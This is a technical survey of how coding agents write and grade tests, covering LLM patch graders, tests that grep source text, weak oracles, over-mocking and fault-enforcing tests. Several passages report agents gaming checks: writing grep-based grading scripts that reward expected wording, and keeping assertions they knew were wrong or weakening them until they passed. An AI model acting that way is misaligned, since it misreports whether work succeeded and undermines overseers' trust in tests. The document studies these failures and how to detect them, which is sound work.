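The reader may well be worse at recognising wrong patches than correct ones. The last row of the table uses the accuracy rates from the 170 difficult pairs, where Opus correctly judged 93 percent of the equivalent pairs and 83 percent of the non-equivalent ones.

| Reader | Wrong among accepted, if 80 of 100 are right | Wrong among accepted, if 30 of 100 are right |
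|---|---|---|
| None, every patch accepted | 20% | 70% |
| 93% accurate on right and wrong patches | 2% | 15% |
| 93% accurate on right patches, 83% on wrong ones | 4% | 30% |

Even the weaker reader removes most of the bad patches. But a reader that seems dependable when checking a strong agent's patches can be a poor safeguard for a weak agent. In Lin and colleagues' study, one agent that used a small open model fixed only about 10 percent of its bugs. If a reader judged both correct and incorrect patches with 93 percent accuracy, about 40 percent of the patches it accepted from that agent would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks that use a language model as the grader.

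If an agent retries and submits three different wrong patches for a bug, the chance that the reader accepts at least one rises from 7 to about 20 percent, assuming the reader's errors are independent. In training, an accepted wrong patch also earns a reward, so the model may learn to write more like it. Rejecting a correct patch does less harm because it only wastes an attempt.

Zeng and colleagues saw little damage of this kind when they used their trained reader to reward a coding model. The model solved 62.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4 percent for one rewarded by running the tests. Their reader had the reference fix for every training task, which an agent working on a new bug would not have.

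## Tests that search the source text

A test can also judge a patch without running it. A source-text test opens the program's source file, reads it as text and looks for a string or pattern. If `last_page` is in a file called `pagination.py`, an agent that has just written the tempting fix might add this test:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_last_page_rounds_up():
    source = Path("pagination.py").read_text()
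    assert "math.ceil" in source
```

The test runner reports a pass as it would for any other test, although `last_page` never ran. An agent that reads a patch may at least think about what the code does, whereas this test only searches the source text for a nine-character string.

### Four versions of the function

The table compares the test's verdict with what four versions of the function return, at ten articles to a page.

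| The function returns | Text test | 20 articles | 25 articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `math.ceil(total / size)` | pass | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| `math.ceil(total / size) + 1` | pass | **3** | **4** | 1 |
| `total // size + 1  # or math.ceil?` | pass | **3** | 3 | 1 |
| `max(1, -(-total // size))` | fail | 2 | 3 | 1 |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

The test rejects the only correct version because that version rounds up without `math.ceil`. The correct code flips the sign before and after dividing with Python's `//`, which rounds down. To divide 25 by 10, for example, it computes `-25 // 10`, which is −3, and flips the sign to get 3.

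The first version is the tempting fix. The second returns one page too many for every non-empty list. The third is the original bug with a comment added. A patch that called `math.ceil` without importing `math` would also pass, and then every call to the function would crash. This oracle is neither sound nor complete, as Barr and colleagues use those terms.

The ordinary test on 20 articles also misses the tempting fix, but it would reject the second and third versions and accept the fourth.

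### Why it looks like a good test

An agent with the red/green habit would run the text test on the original code and see it fail, because the original doesn't contain `math.ceil`. The test passes after the fix, so it meets the definition of a fail-to-pass test.

But a test can meet that definition by detecting any difference between the two versions. The test on 20 articles detects a change in what the function returns, while the text test detects only a change in the source code's wording. A search for any other phrase that the patch introduced would also meet the definition, even if the phrase were in a comment.

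*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a project at Alibaba that turned pull requests into training tasks for coding agents. For each pull request, an agent set up the software and wrote a script to grade future patches. The script had to fail on the buggy code and succeed on the fixed code, and the agent could switch between the two versions to check. Some agents met this condition by writing scripts that used grep, a command that searches files for text. In one case, the script looked for particular code structures from the fix to a Scala program. Such a script would reward a model for writing the expected code, whether or not its patch worked.

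The researchers added a second condition that requires the script to run the code being tested. A detector, which runs on the same language model as the agent, checks each script while the agent is still working and rejects any that only search the source.

### A wrong column name in Aveloxis

Aveloxis is a program that collects data about code repositories into a database. *Artificial Intelligence can Erase Technical Debt* describes how Goggins built it with Claude Code over five days in April 2026. The Aveloxis testing guide, *Testing*, uses the term "source-contract tests" for tests that search the implementation file for certain text.

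One of these tests covered a database update that filled in missing values. The update used the column `created_at`, but the real table stored the date in `data_collection_date`. The test searched the source for `MAX(created_at)`, found it and passed. The update then failed on the production database because `created_at` didn't exist.

A test that searches the source text usually looks for a phrase copied from the program being tested, so if the patch contains a mistake, the test may fail when someone corrects it.

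Another source-contract test in Aveloxis failed even though nothing was wrong. Go's standard formatting tool had realigned some lines, which changed the spacing the test expected. The maintainers rewrote the test to ignore spacing. Their guide doesn't say whether Claude Code or a person wrote either test.

### Tests that a comment could satisfy

Security benchmarks have had the same problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) draws 226 known vulnerabilities from CVE-Factory, an existing collection that includes tests for each one. Five security experts found these tests unfit for grading. Many of the tests inspected the source text, and in some cases a patch could pass the security tests by adding specific comments. With an agent's help, the experts rewrote the tests for every vulnerability they had selected, so that each security test attacks the running program and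 checks the result.

Wu and colleagues then added a check to catch any remaining tests that search the source text. They pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the security tests to fail on the result. For `last_page`, this means adding `# return max(1, math.ceil(total / size))` above the buggy line. The test on 20 articles fails on that file, as it should, but the text test passes, so the check catches it.

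### Rejecting correct patches

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports many cases of the opposite error, failing a correct patch. Agents received a task and wrote a program to decide whether any proposed solution was right. On 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the programs from 19 models rejected 90.6 percent of bad patches on average, but accepted only 40.2 percent of good ones. Some of the programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex rejected valid fixes before running anything, because they required a patch to contain particular text or change a particular place. Timeouts and crashes were among the other causes of wrong rejections.

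A restriction like this can pass the agent's own checks, as happened with a bug in Django. GPT-6 Astra wrote a grading program that rejected any patch that touched a file named `__init__.py` or either of two kinds of file that can interfere with tests. But many ordinary source files are named `__init__.py`, and the reference fix changed one. The program rejected the reference fix and the variations on it, which were all four of the correct patches in the hidden set.

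The agent had tried its program on a correct patch, which passed, but that patch edited `query.py`, so the ban on `__init__.py` never applied. When the same model worked in Claude Code, it wrote a program without the ban. That program accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten bad ones, so the ban wasn't needed to catch the bad patches.

An agent that runs the `math.ceil` test only on its own patch makes the same mistake. The test passes on that patch and would also pass on the full fix. To find the problem, the agent has to run the test on a correct patch that is worded differently, which the test would wrongly reject.

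### Why an agent might write one

The best-documented reason for searching the source text is that running the code takes too much work. Aveloxis's guide recommends tests that run the code, but allows a text search for parts of a database query when a real test would require setting up a complicated database.

A missing library could have the same effect. If `pagination.py` imports a database driver that isn't installed, a test that imports `last_page` crashes before it reaches the assertion, while a test that reads the file as text still runs. This reason is plausible, but none of the cases above documents it. The better solution would be to move `last_page` into a file that doesn't need the driver, or to mock the driver and still call the real function.

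Sometimes the agent isn't allowed to run the code. Under the prompt in *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents write tests for reported bugs, the agent may not run the tests or even import the program. It then can't check whether a test that calls the code will work, so searching the source text may seem safer. The prompt also includes an instruction to test observable behaviour, not implementation details, presumably to prevent this shortcut.

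Asking an agent only for a test may also encourage an empty one. A freeCodeCamp tutorial suggests that agents write tests because someone asked for one or out of habit, and that nothing checks whether the test is meaningful. Its example calls the function and asserts only that the result isn't `None`, so it supports the general point but isn't a test that searches the source text.

The incentive is clearer in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because the agent had to write a script that told two versions apart, and searching the source text for the edit does that with little effort. Bercovich (2026) offers a related explanation in *Good Benchmarks*, based on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Task writers often base a test on their own solution instead of the instructions, so the test rejects other valid answers. An agent could easily do the same, because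 the patch it has just written is in its context.

### How often it happens

No published study appears to have measured how often agents write tests that search the source text in ordinary work. Existing studies of agent-written tests classify assertions in other ways. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) sorts them into weak and strong by assertion method, while *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) sorts them by the form of the check. Under the second scheme, `assert "math.ceil" in source` has the same form as a useful assertion that a key is present in a returned dictionary.

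The closest measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who had nine models write grading scripts for 320 pull requests. They used a detector to flag scripts that distinguished the code before the change from the code after it without properly running the code. The share of attempts flagged ranged from 2.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro (9 of 320) to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 (32 of 320). Among scripts that failed on the old code and passed on the new code, the detector flagged about 4 to 12 percent.

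Those figures can't be applied to the tests that agents add to a project while fixing a bug, because these agents were writing standalone scripts, often for software that was difficult to build, and their instructions rewarded telling the versions apart. The count also depends on the judgement of the language model that flagged the scripts. Still, even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the second-highest success rate, produced 23 flagged scripts. Chen and colleagues' own model produced 13, even though flagged scripts had been removed from its training examples.

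### When searching the text is right

Some rules are about the source text itself, so a test for them has to read the file. Linters do this routinely when they enforce naming or layout rules. Aveloxis uses a test to enforce its rule that every Go file must begin with a standard line naming its licence, which can't be checked by running the program.

Similarly, some tests ban particular code. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes a check that fails if a project file still references `packages.config`, an older way of listing libraries. Aveloxis has a test that fails if anyone restores a configuration field that the developers removed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, does most of its grading through the program's external interface. Its few checks that read source code enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as which programming language to use.

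Source-text tests are also reasonable for generated files. A test can rerun the generator and compare its output with the stored file to catch manual edits and missed updates.

Even for these rules, a plain text search can give the wrong result. A comment explaining why the project banned a library would match a search for the library's name, while a linter that parses the code can ignore the comment. An example in Microsoft's documentation requires a JavaScript test file to contain `expect`, the usual start of an assertion, but a comment containing the word would also satisfy that requirement.

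A test in the PostgreSQL package pg_local_cache is harder to classify. It searches the package's C code for patterns meant to keep processes from interfering with each other when they update shared counters. A fault of that kind might appear only occasionally in a running program, so a text search could be useful alongside a test that runs the code. But the search can't show that the counters are right. Aveloxis's maintainers recognized the same limit in text tests after their failed update, and they now also ask for a test against a fresh database whenever a text test covers a query that uses another table's columns.

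### Finding source-text tests

The most direct evidence is a coverage report from running the `math.ceil` test alone, which shows that no line of `pagination.py` ran. A report on the whole suite may show the function as covered because other tests ran it. If the test file also imports `last_page`, Python executes the line that defines the function, so the line to check is the `return` inside it.

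Coverage alone can't show whether a test searches the source. A test that only searches the source gives zero coverage of `last_page`, but so does a test that replaces the function with a mock, and so can a test that starts the program in a separate process that the coverage tool doesn't follow. An agent could also write a test that gets full coverage by calling `last_page(20, 10)`, ignores the answer and then searches the file for `math.ceil`.

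A scan of the test code can find tests that search the program's source text. It looks for commands that read files, such as `read_text` in Python, `os.ReadFile` in Go or `grep` in a shell script, and checks whether they open the program's source. Someone still has to review the matches because some are legitimate. Licence checks read source files, and compiler tests use them as input. The scan can also miss a test that reads the file through a helper function defined elsewhere.

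In *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent checks every assertion in a training task for requirements that the task description doesn't support, including exact wording and internal structure. The agent replaces those assertions with checks on behaviour. If an assertion depends on a private part of the code and has no such replacement, the researchers discard the task.

Pasting the fix in as a comment, as Wu and colleagues do, needs no review and takes one extra run, but it exposes only tests that also search comments. A more careful text test could parse `pagination.py` and look for a real call to `math.ceil`. It would correctly fail when the fix appears only in a comment, but it would still accept `math.ceil(total / size) + 1`. An evaluation needs a mutant that keeps the call and changes the answer to expose that test.

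## What agent-written tests assert in public repositories

Source-text tests never call the code, and other tests call it but check too little or compare the result with a wrong answer. Several studies from 2026 look for such problems in tests that agents added to public projects on GitHub. Two of their main figures seem to conflict. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, find weak or missing oracles in 80.2 percent of their sample, while *Beyond Test Presence* classes only 14.63 percent of agents' assertions as weak.

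### Eight kinds of oracle

Both studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests. Banik and colleagues took 33,596 pull requests by five agents (Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. The agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, so their models are well behind current ones. For each test file in a pull request, the researchers joined all the agent's edits into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A script then searched the added lines for assertions and sorted each patch into one of eight categories. Applied to `last_page`, they look like this:

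| What the added lines check | Rated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | weak | `last_page(20, 10)` |
| That a result exists | weak | `assert last_page(20, 10) is not None` |
| Only that something is true or false | weak | `assertTrue(last_page(20, 10))` |
| Only that the code called a mock | weak | `db.count_articles.assert_called_once()` |
| Only that output matches a stored copy | weak | `expect(footer).toMatchSnapshot()` |
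| A value | strong | `assert last_page(20, 10) == 2` |
| An error, a type or an item's presence | strong | `with pytest.raises(ZeroDivisionError): last_page(20, 0)` |
| Two or more strong kinds | strong | the previous two together |

The first four weak examples pass on the buggy function, which returns 3. The fifth also passes if someone stored the copy before the fix.

Patches that only compared values made up 11.3 percent of the sample, and patches with several strong kinds of assertion made up 5.7 percent. But a strong rating doesn't mean the test is good. `assert last_page(20, 10) == 3` counts as strong because it compares a value, even though 3 is the wrong answer. The test that checks the source text for `math.ceil` would probably count as strong too.

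The 80.2 percent also includes patches that were never meant to add an assertion. Many projects keep a table of inputs and expected results, and a single test checks every row. An agent that adds the row `(20, 10, 2)` to such a table has written an exact test of the bug, but the script rates the patch as weak because the added line contains no assertion. The script would give the same rating to an edit that only renames a variable.

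Banik and colleagues therefore also report separately on new test files, where the patch is the whole file. Among these files, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18 percent for Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. These figures are more informative than the combined figure for all agents, which depends heavily on Codex because it wrote 65 percent of the pull requests.

The agent's task mattered as well. Strong oracles appeared in 25.6 percent of test patches in bug fixes and 18.2 percent in new features.

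### Why the other count is so much lower

*Beyond Test Presence* counts assertions in the whole test file, while Banik and colleagues classify patches using only the lines the agent added. If an agent renames a variable in an old test file that contains 20 equality checks, Banik and colleagues' script finds no assertion in the added lines and records one weak patch, while the script from *Beyond Test Presence* records 20 strong assertions.

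Suppose the agent creates a test file that calls `last_page` but asserts nothing. The first study counts another weak patch, so tests without any oracle raise its 80.2 percent figure. They don't affect the second study's 14.63 percent figure, because that study classifies assertions and these tests have none.

The second study also missed most assertions. It covers only Python and looks for calls to functions with names such as `assertEquals`. But in pytest, a popular Python test framework, programmers usually write `assert last_page(20, 10) == 2`, which is a statement, not a function call. The script recognised assertions in only 4,046 of 24,941 randomly chosen agent files (16 percent) and 1,730 of 24,941 human files (7 percent).

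Among recognised assertions, 11.92 percent were weak in human-written tests, close to the 14.63 percent in agent-written tests. This similarity is little evidence of how the two compare overall, because the recognised assertions come from a small and probably unusual part of the files. *Beyond Test Presence* acknowledges that its trouble with pytest-style assertions invalidates a direct comparison.

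The studies' different definitions of "weak" probably explain little of the gap, because each counts some checks as weak that the other counts as strong. The first study classifies `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as weak and a check that a list contains an item as strong, while the second does the reverse.

### Agents and people in the same project

Neither figure shows whether agents write weaker tests than the people they work with, but *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It covers 114,134 pull requests that maintainers merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents left traces in 18,375 of the pull requests. The study compares pull requests with and without these traces within each project, adjusting for the size of the change.

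When a pull request added tests, those tests were more likely to have an oracle if an agent had taken part (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if 70 percent of the human pull requests had one, about 80 percent of those involving agents would. The measure doesn't capture how strong the oracle was. It also excludes work that maintainers rejected, so agents' unfiltered work may look worse.

Comparing within projects matters because projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents. Across all projects, pull requests with and without agents changed test code almost equally often, at 60.1 and 59.4 percent. Within a project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for pull requests with agents.

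Banik and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared how often maintainers accepted pull requests, because those with several strong kinds of oracle were much larger and came from more popular projects than those with only weak ones. The raw merge rate was lower for the pull requests with strong oracles, at 59.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that strong oracles went with a higher chance of acceptance.

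In the Java study's pull requests that changed only tests, however, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, so this may not hold elsewhere.

### Mocks that hide a broken component

A test can have an exact oracle and still miss a failure because a mock has replaced the part that fails. Suppose the website builds its page footer like this:

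```python
def footer(db):
    total = db.count_articles()
    return f"Page 1 of {last_page(total, 10)}"
```

An agent might test it with a mock database:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_footer():
    db = Mock()
    db.count_articles.return_value = 25
    assert footer(db) == "Page 1 of 3"
```

The test runs the real `footer` and `last_page` and checks the exact text. But Python's `Mock` accepts any method name. If the method in the real database class is called `article_count`, the footer crashes on every page while the test keeps passing. The test also passes if the real method counts unpublished drafts, or if its query uses a column that doesn't exist, as happened in Aveloxis. Writing `Mock(spec=Database)` makes the mock reject method names that the real class lacks, which catches the wrong name but not the other two faults.

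Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often agents add mocks, using about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Their script counted a commit as adding mocks if it added a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy" or "fake" to a test file. Agents did this in 3,934 of their 11,035 commits that touched tests (36 percent), compared with 40,966 of 158,326 other such commits (26 percent).

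Some of that gap reflects which projects use agents. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for everyone else, which the researchers rate as a small effect. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible difference. The comparison also doesn't adjust for commit size, and larger commits are more likely to add a mock.

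The count also doesn't show which mocks were unnecessary. One of the study's examples comes from mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. The test replaces the function `mlflow.evaluate` with a mock, calls another function that relies on it, and checks that the mock was called once. It would pass even if `mlflow.evaluate` were broken. But its name indicates that the test is meant to check that one input is optional, and a mock is reasonable for that.

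Tests that check only a mock seem to be rare. When Banik and colleagues reclassified that category and the stored-copy category as strong, the overall weak share changed by less than one percentage point. The more common risk is therefore a test like `test_footer`, which has a proper assertion but uses a mock that doesn't match the real component.

Project instructions may influence how much agents mock. The agent instruction file in browser-use, a browser automation project, reads "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" and makes an exception only for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, three of which concerned the language model. The home automation project Home Assistant instructs agents to mock external services, and agents added mocks in 61 of 87 test commits there. Two projects are too few to establish that the instructions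 caused the difference.

### Planted faults

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured which faults tests catch, whereas the studies so far describe what tests look like. It investigated why agents' patches are larger than developers' and found that most of the extra edits were tests. To see whether those tests were useful, the researchers planted small faults in the code and recorded which tests failed.

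The patches came from benchmark runs, not contributions to live projects. Eighteen models had worked on SWE-bench Verified in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, and the researchers used only the 6,728 patches that solved their task. Of these, 81.5 percent edited a test file. The researchers planted 1,962 faults across 271 tasks, always in code the agent had changed.

| Tests | Faults caught | 95% interval |
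|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |
| Tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| The task's own tests | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |

The existing tests were at a disadvantage because they predate the code that contained the faults. The task's own tests are a fairer comparison because they include tests that developers wrote for the same change. The agents' tests came within nine points of the task's tests and caught 102 faults (5.2 percent of the total) that the task's tests missed.

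These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that four-fifths of agents' tests check almost nothing. The models are much newer than those in AIDev, and all the tasks are in Python. The counting method also matters. Goel and colleagues found that 72.0 percent of the agents' test edits either added a test with an assertion or changed part of a test that already had one.

Agents rarely checked that their tests could fail. Only 8.7 percent of the patches with test edits came from runs in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it. That share was 38.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 29.1 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In 52.0 percent of the patches with test edits, the agent wrote all its tests after its last necessary change to the code. A test that the agent never saw fail can still be good, as the planted faults show, but the agent had no evidence of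 that when it reported the bug fixed.

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to write new ones. On average, each agent's tests caught more planted faults than the human-written tests. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex's tests caught only about as many faults as the human-written ones.

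Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote more than seven times as many as the humans, but each covered only 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a human test. Codex was the exception, at 11.6 lines per test. Some of the agents' tests were useless because they still passed when the researchers replaced every function body with a stub that did nothing.

Planted faults show whether a test detects a change in the code, but not whether the test's expected answer is right. Suppose someone tests the original `last_page` with `assert last_page(20, 10) == 3`, and a researcher then plants a fault by changing `+ 1` to `+ 2`. The function returns 4, the test fails, and the fault counts as caught, even though 3 is the buggy answer. This probably had little effect on Goel and colleagues' figures, because they used only patches that had passed the official tests,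 but it matters more when the agent's patch is wrong.

### Expected values copied from the code

Suppose an agent has written the tempting fix, `math.ceil(total / size)`, and wants a test for an empty list. Trying zero is a good habit, and agents seem to have it. *Beyond Test Presence* found zero among the test inputs at a rate of 27.7 percent for agents and 11.2 percent for humans. But the bug report mentions only full pages, so it gives no expected value for an empty list. The agent calls `last_page(0, 10)`, sees 0, and writes:

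```python
def test_no_articles():
    assert last_page(0, 10) == 0
```

The site shows one page even when it has no articles, so the test is wrong to expect zero pages, though zero sounds sensible. The agent chose the input that would expose its mistake, but copied the expected result from the faulty code.

Watching the test fail first doesn't prevent this. The original function returned 1 for an empty list, so the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as red/green development requires. The first failure is a warning that the patch changes the answer for an input that worked before, but an agent that expects the test to fail may not check why it did.

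If a developer later adds the missing `max(1, ...)`, this test fails. The developer then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong, and the test makes it look as if someone deliberately decided that an empty list has no pages. An agent told to keep all tests passing might undo the correct fix.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such tests *fault-enforcing* and measured how often a model writes them. They took 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. The researchers ran each test with and without the fault. The table illustrates the four possible outcomes with `last_page` and gives the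 percentage of generated tests with each outcome.

| Example | With the fault | Without it | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `last_page(20, 10) == 2` | fail | pass | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| `last_page(20, 10) == 3` | pass | fail | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| `last_page(25, 10) == 3` | pass | pass | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| `last_page(25, 10) == 2` | fail | fail | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

In every project, tests that asserted the faulty behavior outnumbered tests that revealed the fault by at least three to one. One of the SciPy faults reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the call to raise that error.

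*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an even simpler example. A model wrote a test with `assertTrue` when given the correct version of a program, and one with `assertFalse` when given a buggy version.

Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment encourages this by letting the model revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the code it was given. A test that exposes a fault fails on that code, and changing the expected value can make it pass. Ordinary test generators also aim for tests that pass on the current code, and they discard any that still fail. Of the tests such a tool would keep, 11 to 29 percent asserted the faulty behavior, depending on the project.

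Those rates don't apply directly to agents fixing reported bugs. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, the faults were ones the existing tests had missed, and the model had no bug report. An agent with a report knows at least one right answer from a source other than the code. For inputs the report doesn't mention, such as the empty list, the agent is in much the same position as Haiku.

The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later versions of each project, putting the same fault back each time. By the end, 83 to 91 percent still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A generated test ended up catching its fault in only seven of 2,480 cases, each time because of an unrelated change. Nobody in the simulation was looking for the faults or revising the tests, but the result does show that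 ordinary development rarely corrects such a test by accident. The projects' own later tests caught 36.3 percent of the faults in SciPy, but only 6.1 percent in Qiskit and 7.6 percent in pandas.

Sometimes an agent recognises that an answer is wrong and asserts it anyway. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for existing projects. They found that in 11.1 percent of the runs, an oracle problem remained in the finished tests. These problems included assertions that preserved behaviour the agent had identified as an error, and assertions the agent had weakened until they no longer checked what they were meant to. An agent that finds a bug this way could report it to the user and leave a failing test with the right answer, but then it couldn't finish by saying that all tests pass.

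## Tests agents write while repairing: 5,000 runs and 619 tasks

Agents also write tests while they work on a patch, whether or not those tests end up in the project. They use these tests to see what the code does and to decide whether they have finished. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether the tests help them fix bugs.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports on 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The first 3,000 come from six models that each attempted the same 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a small agent program in which the model does everything through shell commands. Its standard prompt suggests testing but leaves the details to the model. The researchers changed that prompt for four of the models to produce the other 2,000 runs.

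### How often each model wrote tests

The table shows how often each model created at least one new test file, and what those files contained on average per task. The last column counts only print statements that show a value from the running program, not fixed text.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions | Printed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
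| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | – | – |

A model can evidently do well on this benchmark without writing test files. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 of the 500 tasks, too few for the researchers to analyse, but it solved 359, compared with 371 for Gemini 3 Pro, 317 for Kimi and 300 for DeepSeek.

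GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work, because the count leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed straight into the shell. Lin and colleagues counted test commands in public trajectories from the same agent program. Opus 4.5 ran 10.5 per task, while GPT-5.2 ran 2.0, about three quarters of them in the last third of the run. GPT-5.2 apparently tends to write the patch first and then check it once or twice.

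How often agents wrote test files varied much more between models than between solved and unsolved tasks for the same model. Kimi wrote them on about 98 percent of both solved and unsolved tasks. DeepSeek wrote them on 92 percent of the tasks it solved and 83 percent of those it didn't.

### Tests as a way of looking

Across the five models that wrote tests regularly, the files contained 44,196 printed values and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for each assertion. For `last_page`, such a file might look like this:

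```python
# test_last_page.py
from pagination import last_page

for total in (0, 20, 25):
    print(total, last_page(total, 10))
```

With the tempting fix in place, the script prints 0 pages for an empty list, 2 for 20 articles and 3 for 25. The file is named as a test, but a wrong page count can't make it fail. The model has to act as the oracle by reading the output and noticing that an empty list should have one page.

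This is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code. The agent can try an input without first working out the right answer, and the output may change its next edit. Around three quarters of the prints showed a returned result, an intermediate value or an object's field, which fits that use. But if the agent overlooks a wrong value, nothing in the file will catch it on a later run.

The tests contained few assertions, but more than half of them required an exact value, as `== 2` does. The share ranged from 51.5 to 59.7 percent across the five models.

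### Asking for more tests or fewer

The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file for each task, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks with a test file | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
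| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. The changes in token use were clearer, except for Gemini. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8 percent more output tokens without solving more tasks. Kimi used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks.

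GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. A new test may have helped or misled the agent on some of these tasks. But each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and a second run with the same prompt would also have changed some results.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. For Kimi, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so discouraging tests could mean solving as many as 32 fewer tasks in 500. DeepSeek did worse on the 373 tasks where it stopped writing tests than it did overall, failing 49 it had solved before and solving 28 it had failed. Some of those 49 would probably have failed on any second attempt, because DeepSeek had written tests more often on tasks it solved, which gives this group an unusually large share of earlier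 successes.

The instruction still allowed Kimi and DeepSeek to run the project's tests and try things in the shell, so the results concern the added value of new test files, not of testing in general. Some of the new runs also used a different version of the agent program from the original runs, which makes small differences in the results harder to interpret.

### Why failed tasks had more test runs

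In the original runs, agents ran their tests an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Hard tasks can cause both the extra test runs and the failures, so this difference doesn't show that testing hurts or wastes effort.

The invented numbers below show how this can happen. In both the easy and the hard group, successful runs include one more test run than failed ones.

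| Tasks | Solved | Test runs when solved | Failed | Test runs when failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 hard | 30 | 9 | 70 | 8 |
| All 200 | 120 | **6.0** | 80 | **7.5** |

Across all 200 tasks, failed attempts include more test runs than successful ones, because most failures come from the hard group, where agents test more whether or not they succeed.

Failure can also directly cause more testing. An agent has a reason to stop once its test passes, but if the test fails, it will usually edit the patch and run the test again. It can repeat this for a long time if it never finds the right fix.

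Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a real reversal of this kind in run length. They compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had reported a similar pattern for a few agents. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful agents took more steps on average (44.0) than the unsuccessful ones (39.6).

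This second comparison removes the effect of difficulty but introduces another problem, because the agents that solve a given task are often the stronger ones. They may take more steps and also be better at everything else. The same caution applies to the finding that agents tended to solve more tasks when they spent more of their steps on validation (a correlation of 0.50). One agent, Trae with a Doubao model, solved 78.5 percent of the tasks while spending almost no steps on validation.

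Changing the prompts gives better evidence on whether writing tests helps, because it altered how often the same model wrote tests on the same tasks. The results show no clear benefit or harm.

### Testing the tests on many patches

An agent's test can help it judge a patch only if the test distinguishes correct patches from incorrect ones. Researchers usually check only that the test fails before the reference fix and passes after it. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also runs each set of tests on many other patches for the same bug, some correct and some incorrect.

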